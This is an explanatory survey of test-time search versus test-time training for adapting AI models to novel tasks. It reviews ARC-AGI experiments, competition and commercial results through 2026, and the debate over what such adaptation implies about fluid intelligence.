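# Test-time search versus test-time training as routes to AI adaptation

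## Controlled experiments on search and training

An AI model that meets a task unlike anything in its training can adapt to it in two main ways. In test-time search, the model generates many candidate answers or programs for the task and the system selects among them, while the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. In test-time training (TTT), the system briefly trains the model on data made from the task itself, which changes the weights before the model answers.

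Much of the evidence about these two routes comes from ARC-AGI, or ARC for short, a series of benchmarks made of novel puzzles. Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, includes a few demonstration pairs, which are input grids of coloured cells shown with their correct output grids. The solver has to work out the hidden rule and apply it to a new input. A search can look for a program that turns every demonstration input into its output, an approach called program synthesis. TTT uses the same pairs as training data.

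An experiment that settled which route works better would test one model on one set of unfamiliar tasks with a fixed amount of computation, and vary only whether that computation is used to generate more candidate answers from frozen weights or to update the weights. Few studies come close to that design. The first studies, in 2024, mostly compared a model with and without TTT on each task. Those comparisons measure how much TTT adds, but not whether search could have added as much.

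### What training adds to a fixed model

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned on synthetic puzzles resembling ARC-AGI-1. For each test puzzle, they used data built from its demonstration pairs to train a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen model. Accuracy on the 400 puzzles of the public evaluation set rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. The same procedure reached 53.0% on a stronger fine-tuned model released by another group. That group's own version of test-time training had scored between 39% and 43% on the same set, so the details of the procedure account for a good part of the result.

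Akyürek and colleagues tested which details of test-time training (TTT) matter by changing them one at a time, using a 1-billion-parameter model and 80 puzzles. Their method trains the model to predict the output of a held-out demonstration pair from the remaining pairs. Training on plain input-output pairs instead reduced the number of solved puzzles by 11 (38%). Leaving out the augmented copies (flips, rotations, recolourings) reduced it by 16 (55%), and sharing one adapter across all puzzles, instead of training a fresh one for each, reduced it by 7 (24%). The paper reports that TTT raised overall accuracy from 5% to 29%, but these losses fit a full-method score of 29 puzzles out of 80, or 36%. Either way, the sample is small, and the team tuned the learning rate and training length on the same 80 puzzles.

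Rotated and recoloured copies have a large effect because people know in advance that an ARC rule usually still holds after these changes. Part of what looks like learning from a few examples therefore rests on knowledge that the researchers supplied. The same team also tested TTT without such transformations on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 language and logic tasks, with ten examples of each. The gain was smaller. Averaged over five random draws, TTT scored 57.8%, compared with 50.5% for in-context learning, which puts the ten examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Scores for matching parentheses rose a great deal, while those for evaluating Boolean expressions, which calls for step-by-step computation, fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

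The 47.1% system on ARC also voted over predictions for transformed versions of each puzzle, so some of its reported gain may come from extra inference. Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater*, measured the effects of voting and fine-tuning separately. They ran LongT5, an encoder-decoder network, on the private test set of 100 puzzles under a competition limit of two hours on one P100 graphics processor. The model scored 5% when predicting directly. Voting over transformed copies with frozen weights raised the score to 13%, and adding a short round of fine-tuning before the vote raised it to 39%. (The paper calls the last step a 300% boost, meaning that the score tripled.) Nobody outside the competition had access to these puzzles, so leakage into the training data is a much smaller concern than with the public set.

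Cole and Osman also trained a larger version of the model on about a tenth of the data. It scored 18% with frozen weights, compared with 13% for the fully trained base model, but only 26% with fine-tuning, compared with 39%. They infer that long practice on ARC-like puzzles prepares a network to learn quickly at test time. However, the two models differ in both size and training data, and a larger network completes fewer updates within the two-hour limit. The time limit cannot fully explain the larger model's smaller gain, because a small version trained on the same reduced data also gained less from fine-tuning than the base model did. Its score rose by a factor of 2.4, compared with 3 for the base model.

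The frozen model was at a large disadvantage in both studies. Voting over transformed copies is a limited form of search that produces only a handful of grids and can't check any of them. Neither study included a condition in which the frozen model used the fine-tuning time to generate and test more candidates.

### Writing programs against predicting grids

In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned copies of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same synthetic puzzles, which a language model had produced by recombining 100 hand-written solutions. Copies trained for induction, or finding an explicit rule before applying it, wrote up to 2,048 Python programs per puzzle, and the system kept those that reproduced every demonstration output. Copies trained for transduction, or answering without an explicit rule, wrote the output grid directly,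 using a beam search that tracked the 20 most probable partial grids. Both kinds had the same starting weights, architecture and training problems, and differed only in the form of the answer and the test-time procedure that goes with it.

This core experiment compares searching over programs with direct prediction. It does not test TTT, because no weights changed at test time.

Neither approach was clearly better. With the cheapest synthetic data, induction solved 11.07% of the public evaluation puzzles and transduction 13.50%. With better-written puzzle descriptions, induction solved 18.78% and transduction 15.25%. More surprisingly, each kind of model failed on most of the puzzles the other solved. Any two networks will differ somewhat by chance, so Li and colleagues trained many copies of each kind from different random starts. Copies of the same kind tended to solve the same puzzles,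 but solutions did not correlate across kinds, so some puzzles evidently suit programs and others suit direct prediction.

On a second benchmark, ConceptARC, which sorts puzzles by the concept they illustrate, programs did best at counting, while direct prediction did best at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal than vertical. Li and colleagues think ConceptARC may have favoured direct prediction because each puzzle illustrates a single concept, and they see combining several concepts as the particular strength of programs.

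Induction and transduction fail differently, which makes them easy to combine. The system can run an induced program on the demonstration pairs, so it can usually detect when induction has failed, although about 9% of the programs that fit every demonstration still gave the wrong test output. Transduction always outputs a grid, but the system has no comparable way to check it. The combined system therefore tries induction first and uses transduction when that fails. It scored 26.5%, compared with 18.78% for the better single model.

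Li and colleagues added TTT when they scaled up to 400,000 synthetic puzzles and 20,000 sampled programs. Induction alone reached 38%. Transduction reached 29.1% with no test-time help, 35.3% when it ranked candidate grids by how well they held up across transformed copies, 39.3% with TTT, and 43% with both. Ranking alone added about 6 points and training about 10, but together they added only 14, so extra inference could provide part of the gain from weight updates. The full ensemble reached 56.75%.

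To examine whether training makes program search redundant, Akyürek and colleagues applied their TTT procedure to Li and colleagues' direct-prediction model. That kind of model had previously solved 42.2% of the puzzles that program synthesis solved; with TTT, it solved 73.5%. They took this as a sign that TTT teaches a network some of the systematic patterns that programs capture. That may be right, but a model that solves more puzzles overall will solve more of any given subset, so higher overall accuracy explains some of the rise. Adding the program synthesiser still raised the score from 53.0% to 61.9%. The competition organisers' report, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), put the best entries that used only one of the two approaches at around 40% and found that every top score came from combining them.

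### Training on the products of search

Using search to generate the training data combines the two routes more closely than merging the answers of two separate models. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) describes such a system, called SOAR. A language model writes 3,000 programs for a puzzle and then makes 3,000 attempts at repairing the promising ones. The system fine-tunes the model on these attempts and searches again. Relabelling also makes every failed program a worked example, since the program correctly solves the puzzle defined by its actual outputs.

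The experiment held the search budget at 6,000 attempts per puzzle and compared frozen models with trained ones on the public evaluation set. The training had two stages, and the scores separate them:

| Model | Search with frozen weights | After learning on ARC's training puzzles | After two more rounds on the test puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 7B | 14.25% | 33.0% | 36.25% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 14B | 19.87% | 39.1% | 42.75% |
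| Qwen-2.5-Coder 32B | 25.25% | 41.1% | 44.38% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 25.62% | 39.8% | 44.88% |
| Mistral-Large-2 | 26.25% | 40.1% | 45.50% |

Training more than doubled the smallest model's score, but most of the gain came before the system had worked on any test puzzles. Test-time training, shown only in the last column, adds three to five points. The middle column doesn't isolate what a model gains from its own searches, because those models learned from the pooled search records of all five models. When the 7B model trained only on programs from its own searches, over fewer rounds, it reached 19.9%. SOAR is therefore strong evidence that search produces good training data, but weaker evidence for adapting to the task at hand. Its test-time rounds also trained one model on all 400 test puzzles together, whereas Akyürek and colleagues adapted to each puzzle separately.

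CompressARC, which Liao and Gu (2025) present in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, is at the opposite extreme. The network has only 76,000 parameters, starts from random weights, and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve, with the answer removed. Training pushes it towards the shortest description of the puzzle, on the principle that a compact account of the demonstration pairs tends to capture the rule behind them. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. According to the competition report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), each puzzle takes about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and the method uses only gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, with no branching search.

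CompressARC cannot show whether search or training works better, because it has no frozen version for comparison. Its network starts from random weights, which hold no knowledge to guide a search. It does show that weight updates can solve some novel puzzles without pretraining, using only information from the puzzle itself and the network's design.

### Search and weight updates outside ARC

ARC puzzles are small and have a single right answer, but researchers have also used test-time training on problems in mathematics and engineering where a single attempt can run to thousands of words or lines of code. AlphaProof, a prominent example from Google DeepMind, is a theorem-proving system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes how AlphaProof generates a curriculum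 of easier, related problems for each test problem and practises on them by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The medal score is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much this practice contributed.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran a closer comparison. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains a language model on its own attempts at a single open problem with a numerical score, such as the running time of a piece of code. Each run has 50 steps of 512 attempts, 25,600 in all, and costs about $500. The control gives the same model, gpt-oss-120b, 25,600 attempts with its weights frozen and keeps the best one.

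The method differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in two ways. First, most attempts start from a good earlier solution rather than from scratch, with some allowance for less-explored ones. Second, the training objective favours rare successes over a good average. Instead of the expected reward E[R], it maximises log E[exp(βR)], where a larger β gives more weight to the highest-scoring attempts. This objective is suitable because a researcher trying to set a record needs only one excellent solution.

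The trained model beat the frozen one on every problem for which the paper reports both, but the margins varied widely. In a competition to speed up a GPU kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics processor), the trained model's best entry took 1,161 microseconds on an H100 chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry and 5,390 for the frozen model's best. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a question in number theory where a smaller bound is better, the trained model reached 0.380876 and the frozen model 0.380906. The frozen model's result was already better than the 0.380924 from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search system, which repeatedly modifies the best solutions found so far.

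Choosing the best of many independent attempts is a weak kind of search, however. A stronger control builds on earlier solutions while the weights stay frozen, and on the kernel problem Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested that as well. The best running times, in microseconds, were:

| | Every attempt starts afresh | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights frozen | 5,352 | 2,061 |
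| Weights trained | 5,274 | 1,203 |

This comparison is the most informative of the group. Reuse alone more than halved the running time, and adding training cut it by a further 42%. Training without reuse achieved almost nothing. The objective also mattered. When training with reuse targeted the ordinary expected reward, it reached only 1,986, barely better than reuse with no weight updates. On this problem, weight updates are worthwhile when they build on a good search and use an objective that suits the goal.

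This comparison covers only one problem, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might improve the weaker variants. They also ran OpenEvolve, an open-source evolutionary search with frozen weights, on some of the other problems. On one dataset in a task of removing noise from single-cell biology data, OpenEvolve nearly matched the trained model, scoring 0.70 against 0.71. It was also at a disadvantage, because its long prompts overran the available context and cut many attempts short. TTT-Discover applies only to problems where attempts earn a graded score, which excludes those whose only feedback is pass or fail.

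### The problem of equal compute

Two runs with the same number of attempts can use different amounts of computation. Pourcel and colleagues use a standard approximation that a model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations to generate a token of text and about 6N to train on one. SOAR generates 6,000 programs per puzzle and trains on about 100 examples, so training adds only 5% to the computation. TTT-Discover trains on every attempt it generates, so by the same approximation a trained run could use up to four times the computation of a frozen run with the same number of attempts. The difference in time would be smaller, since a model generates text one token at a time but trains on a whole sequence at once.

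How much this matters depends on whether the frozen model could still have improved. On the kernel problem, its scores had stopped improving well before the end, even when it reused earlier solutions, so three or four times as many attempts would probably not have closed the gap. On the Erdős problem, the two results differed by 0.00003, and the extra computation could plausibly account for that difference.

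Pourcel and colleagues matched total operations in one comparison. They gave the frozen 7B model 12,600 attempts per puzzle, to match the compute for two rounds of 6,000 attempts and the training between them, and it still scored well below the model that had trained once. In a separate test, the frozen model's score levelled off after about 5,200 attempts. The matched comparison is good evidence that learning can beat further search with equal compute, but it covers only the first round of learning on ARC's training puzzles, where the system could look up the correct answers. The later rounds on test puzzles, the ones that count as TTT, had no such control.

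Which method scores higher can also depend on the size of the budget. With 20,000 programs per puzzle, induction solved 38% of the public evaluation puzzles, while direct prediction without TTT solved 35.3%. When Li and colleagues cut their system down to fit the competition's hardware, with fewer than 400 programs per puzzle and no TTT, induction solved 14% and direct prediction 32.25%. On the private test set, the smaller system's scores were 4% for induction and 18% for direct prediction.

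## Competition results and deployed models, 2020 to 2026

ARC competitions give all entrants unseen puzzles and the same compute limit, two conditions that most of the controlled experiments lacked. But teams choose their own models, training data and methods, so a leaderboard ranks whole systems. Only a description of how a system works can show whether it relied on search, TTT or both.

ARC Prize, the organisation that has run the contests since 2024, uses two hidden sets of puzzles. Final contest scores come from the private set, which it uses only to test offline entries. Commercial models run on their providers' computers, where puzzles could leak, so ARC Prize tests them on the semi-private set. The two sets contain different puzzles, so small differences between scores on them mean little.

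### From brute force to test-time training

The first contest ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. The winner, icecuber, used brute-force program search and solved 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2024*, no deep-learning entry passed 1%. All the 2020 entries pooled together solved 49%, so low-compute, brute-force search could already solve nearly half the set. A later score of 50% therefore does not by itself show that a system can do something brute force cannot.

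By the end of 2023 the top score had risen only to 33%. *ARC Prize 2024* attributes every leading result before 2024 to program search, but it also reports that MindsAI, the team of Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, held that 33% score and had started using test-time training in 2023. Cole and Osman also credit their method with helping to win that year's contest, the ARCathon. The move to test-time training therefore began a year earlier than the summary in *ARC Prize 2024* suggests.

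In the 2024 contest, each entry had 12 hours on one P100 graphics processor, without internet access, to solve 100 private puzzles. MindsAI scored 55.5% with test-time training (TTT) but chose not to publish its code, which made it ineligible for a prize. The ARChitects won first prize with 53.5%, also using TTT.

The ARChitects' system combines test-time training with search, so its 53.5% score reflects both. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026), the system first trains a language model further on the puzzle's demonstration pairs, then runs a depth-first search over possible answers. The search writes an output grid piece by piece, and backs up to try another continuation when the partial grid's probability falls below a cut-off. Finally, the system ranks the completed grids by the probability the model assigns them when the puzzle is rotated or reflected.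 The model's own probability is the only check on a candidate grid.

Pure search did about as well under looser rules. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes Jeremy Berman's evolutionary search, which used a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It scored 53.6% on the semi-private set, in a separate ranking that allowed internet access and up to $10,000 of calls to commercial models. That budget covered 500 puzzles, while a Kaggle entry had about $10 of computing for 100 puzzles, so the allowance per puzzle was about 200 times as large.

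The same ranking roughly shows how much search added. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14% from a single direct prompt. GPT-4o scored 5% that way, and 43% when Ryan Greenblatt used it to write and debug thousands of programs per puzzle. Akyürek and colleagues' TTT system scored 47.5% on the same set. Either route could bring a model that was weak on its own to solving around half the puzzles. A brute-force search with no language model took third place on Kaggle with 40%, the same score as the second-placed entry, which combined TTT and program synthesis.

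### ARC-AGI-2 and the cost of accuracy

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, keeping the coloured grids but making the rules harder. Case and Danger summarise the main changes in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. The designers removed puzzles that brute force could solve, measured difficulty on human testers, and usually combined two or more rules in one puzzle. At least two people with no prior training solved each puzzle.

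Scores fell sharply in 2025. NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, won with 24.03% on the private set at $0.20 per puzzle. The ARChitects came second with 16.53% and MindsAI third with 12.64%. *ARC Prize 2025* attributes all three results to progress in test-time training and in combining several predictors.

NVARC followed the ARChitects' design with a smaller model of at most 4 billion parameters. Before the contest, the team trained it on 3.26 million augmented puzzle samples, many of them synthetic. During the test, the system trained a new adapter for each puzzle. The winning entry also included components based on the Tiny Recursive Model, a 7-million-parameter network that repeatedly revises a draft answer (ARC Prize, 2025). The 24.03% score therefore doesn't show how much per-puzzle training or any other component contributed.

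The startup Poetiq used test-time search. Its harness (the software around a model that controls its memory, tools and repeated attempts) puts a commercial model, Gemini 3 Pro, through repeated rounds of refinement on each puzzle without changing its weights. ARC Prize verified that this raised the model's score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

NVARC's system cost less than a hundredth as much as Poetiq's, but Gemini 3 Pro, even without a harness, scored seven points higher than NVARC's system for about four times the cost. These prices cover only the test itself, not pretraining, which is probably the largest difference in cost between a frontier commercial model and a 4-billion-parameter one.

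### Commercial models in 2026

A year later, commercial models had nearly reached the maximum score on all three benchmarks. In ARC Prize's *Results* table, which runs to 20 November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are within about two percentage points of it on each. In late 2025, the best verified score for a commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 without a special harness was 37.6%.

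Published descriptions of these tests suggest that the models' weights stayed fixed. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt describes two ways of running the model. They differ in the notes and reasoning they carry from one request to the next, and neither updates the weights. This evidence is strong but circumstantial, because only the provider can see everything that happens behind a commercial interface.

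During a test, the visible change is in the amount of reasoning. ARC Prize tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, at several levels of effort. With the same weights, its score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 22.8% at the low setting to 42.4% at the highest reported. A chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, is a search in the broad sense when the model proposes a rule, finds a mismatch and tries another, even without a separate program to generate and test candidates. But more reasoning is not always useful. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

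### Memory between moves on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games. At each turn the system receives a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions, but it isn't told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the system takes on each level with the number people needed when they first played the game. The games have no demonstration pairs, so the usual TTT method has nothing to train on at the start.

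Every frontier model scored below 1% at launch, as The Decoder reported. The later rise owes a great deal to the harness, which decides what a model keeps from one move to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning and condenses long conversations. The best scores under each, from Kamradt's account and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, are far apart:

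| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI had identified the cause in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, according to *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the earliest moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the output to a sixth.

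GPT-6 Astra's results at different effort settings support this explanation. Under the Standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. With its reasoning preserved, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium up. Extra thought on each move helped a lot when the model had to reconstruct the game, but hardly at all when it could continue from earlier work. The gap between the two conditions therefore measures memory within a task, which is distinct from searching more widely or changing the weights.

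Kamradt also observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, with its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. Other teams have built that step into the harness. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which a model writes each game's mechanics as an executable program, tests the program against past moves and uses it to plan new ones. The team left the weights unchanged and reports about 99% on the public games, but it reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model and kept the better result, which inflates the figure. NVIDIA (2026) reports raising Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% with its own agent software.

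The harness can also reverse a ranking. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2% under the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%, but GPT-6.2 is ahead in ARC Prize's results table. For the recent models in the comparison above, the table's figures match the Provider Adapter scores. The table's jump from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July to 99.95% for GPT-6 in September therefore reflects both a better model and a more generous harness.

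### The open contests of 2026

Nguyen and Trinh came closest to a fair comparison of test-time search and test-time training on ARC-AGI-2. They ran three open models under the Kaggle limits of 12 hours on four L4 GPUs per entry, and scored them on the same 120 semi-private puzzles.

| Model | Parameters | What happens during the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC's grid model, improved | 4 billion | Trains on each puzzle, then predicts grids | 33.06% (mean of five runs) |
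| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | Reasons at length, then writes a program and checks it on the demonstration pairs | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion, 6 billion active per token | Reasons with a tool that checks programs | 56.67% |

On identical hardware, reasoning with program checks beat per-puzzle training by a wide margin. However, the reasoning models are much larger, and Nguyen and Trinh did not try test-time training on them, so the result compares models as much as methods. Engineering also affected the ranking, since an earlier set-up of the 27-billion-parameter model scored 26.81%, below the 28.96% average of NVARC's released model. Most of the later gain came from better use of the 12 hours, for example by giving every puzzle one long attempt before starting any second attempts.

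At the other extreme, Case and Danger's AlexNot searches for programs without using a neural network. It evolves candidates towards the shortest program that accounts for the demonstration pairs, and hand-written detectors for basic visual patterns guide the search. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of CPU time and costing $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger compare this score with the top three private scores of 2025, but those systems were tested on hidden puzzles.

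Combined with NVARC, AlexNot reached 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. The fair baseline is NVARC's score on the same leaderboard puzzles, which Nguyen and Trinh put at 27.64% in 2025 and 29.72% for the later released model, rather than its 24.03% on the private set. Against that baseline, the gain is about two to four points. Scores from repeated runs of the same NVARC system have a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so a single combined score is only weak evidence that symbolic search improves results.

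The final results came on 4 December. Faisal reports that four teams passed the 85% Grand Prize threshold on the private ARC-AGI-2 set and that Yi-Chia Chen led with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms the score. Neither account states whether Chen's system searches, trains on each puzzle or does both. The winning code is open source, so others can check, but until they do, the top score is not evidence for either route.

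Tufa Labs won the parallel contest on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%. Its earlier entry, which led at the June milestone, used an open language model that played each game by writing and running Python. ARC Prize (2026) describes the two runners-up as prompted models that look at the board and choose actions. None of the three descriptions includes training during play.

### Familiarity with ARC

A high score is evidence of adaptation only if the puzzles are new to the system. In 2025, ARC Prize found signs that its puzzles were less new to models than intended. While solving one, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses these colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data included a good deal of ARC material. It could not tell whether this was deliberate or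 how much it helped.

The hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, so a model that has practised on enough public material can do well on them even if no hidden puzzles or answers have leaked. This concern also applies to TTT entries. MindsAI pretrained on the public evaluation puzzles in 2024, and NVARC pretrained on millions of puzzle samples.

Testing a model on new puzzles would be a natural way to check whether familiarity raises its score on public ones. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 solved 98.5% of new rules, exactly its score on public puzzles. The equal scores don't rule out an advantage from familiarity, because the same model wrote the new rules and the researchers kept only those it could solve reliably.

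Contest entries and commercial models differ in training data as well as size and budget. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists Kaggle systems with $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, while GPT-6 Astra's two runs on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort cost $17,332 and $26,098. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), which describes an offline ARC-AGI-3 entry that scored 16.53, warns against comparing the two kinds of result directly.

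### The 2024 claims against the record

*ARC Prize 2024* argued that TTT was essential for direct prediction, because no model predicting grids with fixed weights scored above 11%. Results from the time contradict that figure. The report's own leaderboard lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14%. On the private set, Cole and Osman's network reached 13% with voting and no fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues' direct-prediction model reached 18% without TTT. TTT did improve scores, but by less than the report implied. The commercial models of 2026 reason at length before they answer, so their scores don't test the claim about direct prediction. They do count against the broader idea that high scores on ARC require weight updates.

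One of the report's two January 2025 forecasts was that every frontier system would adopt program synthesis or related test-time search within 12 to 24 months. This has largely come true if extended reasoning counts as search. By the end of 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were all reporting ARC results for reasoning systems. The evidence is weaker if the forecast means writing and running programs, because much of that work happens in harnesses that other teams build around the models.

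The report predicted that TTT would take longer to reach products and become popular from 2026, and that it would become the main way for language models to handle tasks outside their training. On ARC, the documented gains of commercial models in 2026 came instead from longer reasoning and better memory between moves. Leaderboards cannot show whether products update weights for particular users, because a company could do so for its customers and still submit a model with fixed weights for testing.

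## What the distinction implies about fluid intelligence and AGI

François Chollet created the ARC benchmarks to test a claim about intelligence, and adaptation at test time is central to that claim. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the ability to learn. As *ARC Prize 2024* restates the definition, an AGI can efficiently acquire new skills and solve novel problems for which nobody designed or trained it. In June 2024 Chollet applied this idea to language models in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

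1. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, not the number of skills it already has.
2. No training set can cover every situation, because the world keeps changing.
3. A frozen model only retrieves and applies patterns stored during training, so it cannot acquire a skill it lacks.
4. General intelligence therefore needs some process that adapts the system to the task at test time, whether by search, by training or by both.

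Under the definition of AGI that Chollet has chosen, a model could have enormous economic value and still not qualify. When Patel asked him about a world in which models did every remote job, Chollet agreed that memorised skills could automate almost anything as long as conditions stayed the same, but he denied that automation is intelligence.

He also granted that training data can substitute for adaptation on a particular benchmark. A developer who generated hundreds of millions of ARC-like puzzles might cover enough of the hidden set to score highly.

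Most of the dispute is about frozen models. Chollet's main example was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said language models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed at nine, although the procedure is the same. He also said Jack Cole's ARC system would score 1% or 2% without test-time training, though Cole and Osman later measured higher scores without it.

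### Learning with frozen weights

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied to Chollet within weeks. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, reported that his program search solved 50% of a sample of 100 public puzzles, with about 8,000 programs for each. He argued that three claims could not all be true:

- Reaching 50% on ARC requires at least a little learning on each puzzle.
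- Choosing among a few thousand programs does not itself count as learning.
- Language models never learn at run time.

Greenblatt rejected the last claim. A few thousand random Python programs would almost never include a correct one, so GPT-4o must have used the demonstration pairs to narrow the range of programs it generated before any were selected. On this view, in-context learning is weak but real learning, and a model can adapt its responses even when its weights are fixed.

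Chollet had already answered a similar point in the interview. Patel had brought up Google's Gemini 1.5, which learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers from a grammar book and a dictionary in its prompt. Chollet assumed that the model had reused a suitable template from its training data. *ARC Prize 2024*, which he co-wrote, classes Greenblatt's system as program synthesis. That suggests he would credit the adaptation to the search around the model and reject the claim that choosing among programs is not learning.

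Neither side's evidence settles whether models do more than retrieve templates. Greenblatt's result doesn't rule out retrieval, because a model that only retrieved templates would also respond differently to different demonstration pairs. But Chollet's explanation can account for any success unless someone can say in advance which templates a model holds. The cipher example is more useful because it leads to a prediction that a model that retrieves should do worse on rare variants of a problem than on common ones of equal difficulty.

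One sceptical reader of the Redwood Research blog said that trying 5,000 programs was more luck than reasoning, and asked for success with fewer than 500. Greenblatt reported 36% with about 256, using an updated version of the method, but the sceptic's view barely changed. Greenblatt accepted that people consciously try fewer candidates, but thought this was a difference of degree. Another reader suggested that fine-tuning and in-context learning are nearly equivalent if the prompt can be long enough.

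In Akyürek and colleagues' test on language and logic tasks, TTT beat in-context learning on the same ten examples by about seven points, which suggests that the two are not fully equivalent. *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners* (2025) also offers a proof that weight updates can improve in-context learning in transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

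In *Specialization after Generalization*, Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) argue that test-time training (TTT) helps because even a large model has too few parameters to represent everything in its training data well. TTT lets the model concentrate its capacity on the few concepts that matter for one task. In their mathematical model, which assumes that a network represents concepts as directions in its internal space, TTT gives a much smaller error than a single general-purpose network, even on test data of the same kind as the training data. To check a key assumption, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into individual concepts, on the ImageNet photo collection. As they had assumed, related images shared only a few concepts.

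This explanation weakens one of Chollet's inferences. He took the gains from TTT as a sign that frozen models cannot handle novelty. If Hübotter and colleagues are right, TTT can also help with familiar tasks, so a higher score after training does not show that the task was new or that the model gained a skill. Training may have improved a skill the model already had. Their account also implies that a model with spare capacity should gain less from TTT, which might be one reason the large commercial models of 2026 did so well on ARC without any known weight updates.

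### Reasoning as search

By December 2024, Chollet no longer treated fixed weights as a barrier to adaptation. An early version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set, and 87.5% using about 172 times as much compute. Six months earlier, he had doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he called the result a breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but not AGI.

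Chollet fitted o3 into his theory by treating it as a search system. He wrote that ordinary language models "memorize, fetch, apply", meaning that they store millions of small programs and run the one that fits the prompt. He suggested that o3 instead searches through possible chains of thought, each acting as a program in plain language, while a second model judges the candidates. He compared this to AlphaZero, a game-playing system that searches a tree of possible moves, but said that the details were speculation.

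The OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese gives a simpler description in The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, saying that the o-series models are still "just" language models, trained with true reinforcement learning. This is consistent with a model that generates one long text and has learned to notice mistakes and try again, with no separate program exploring branches.

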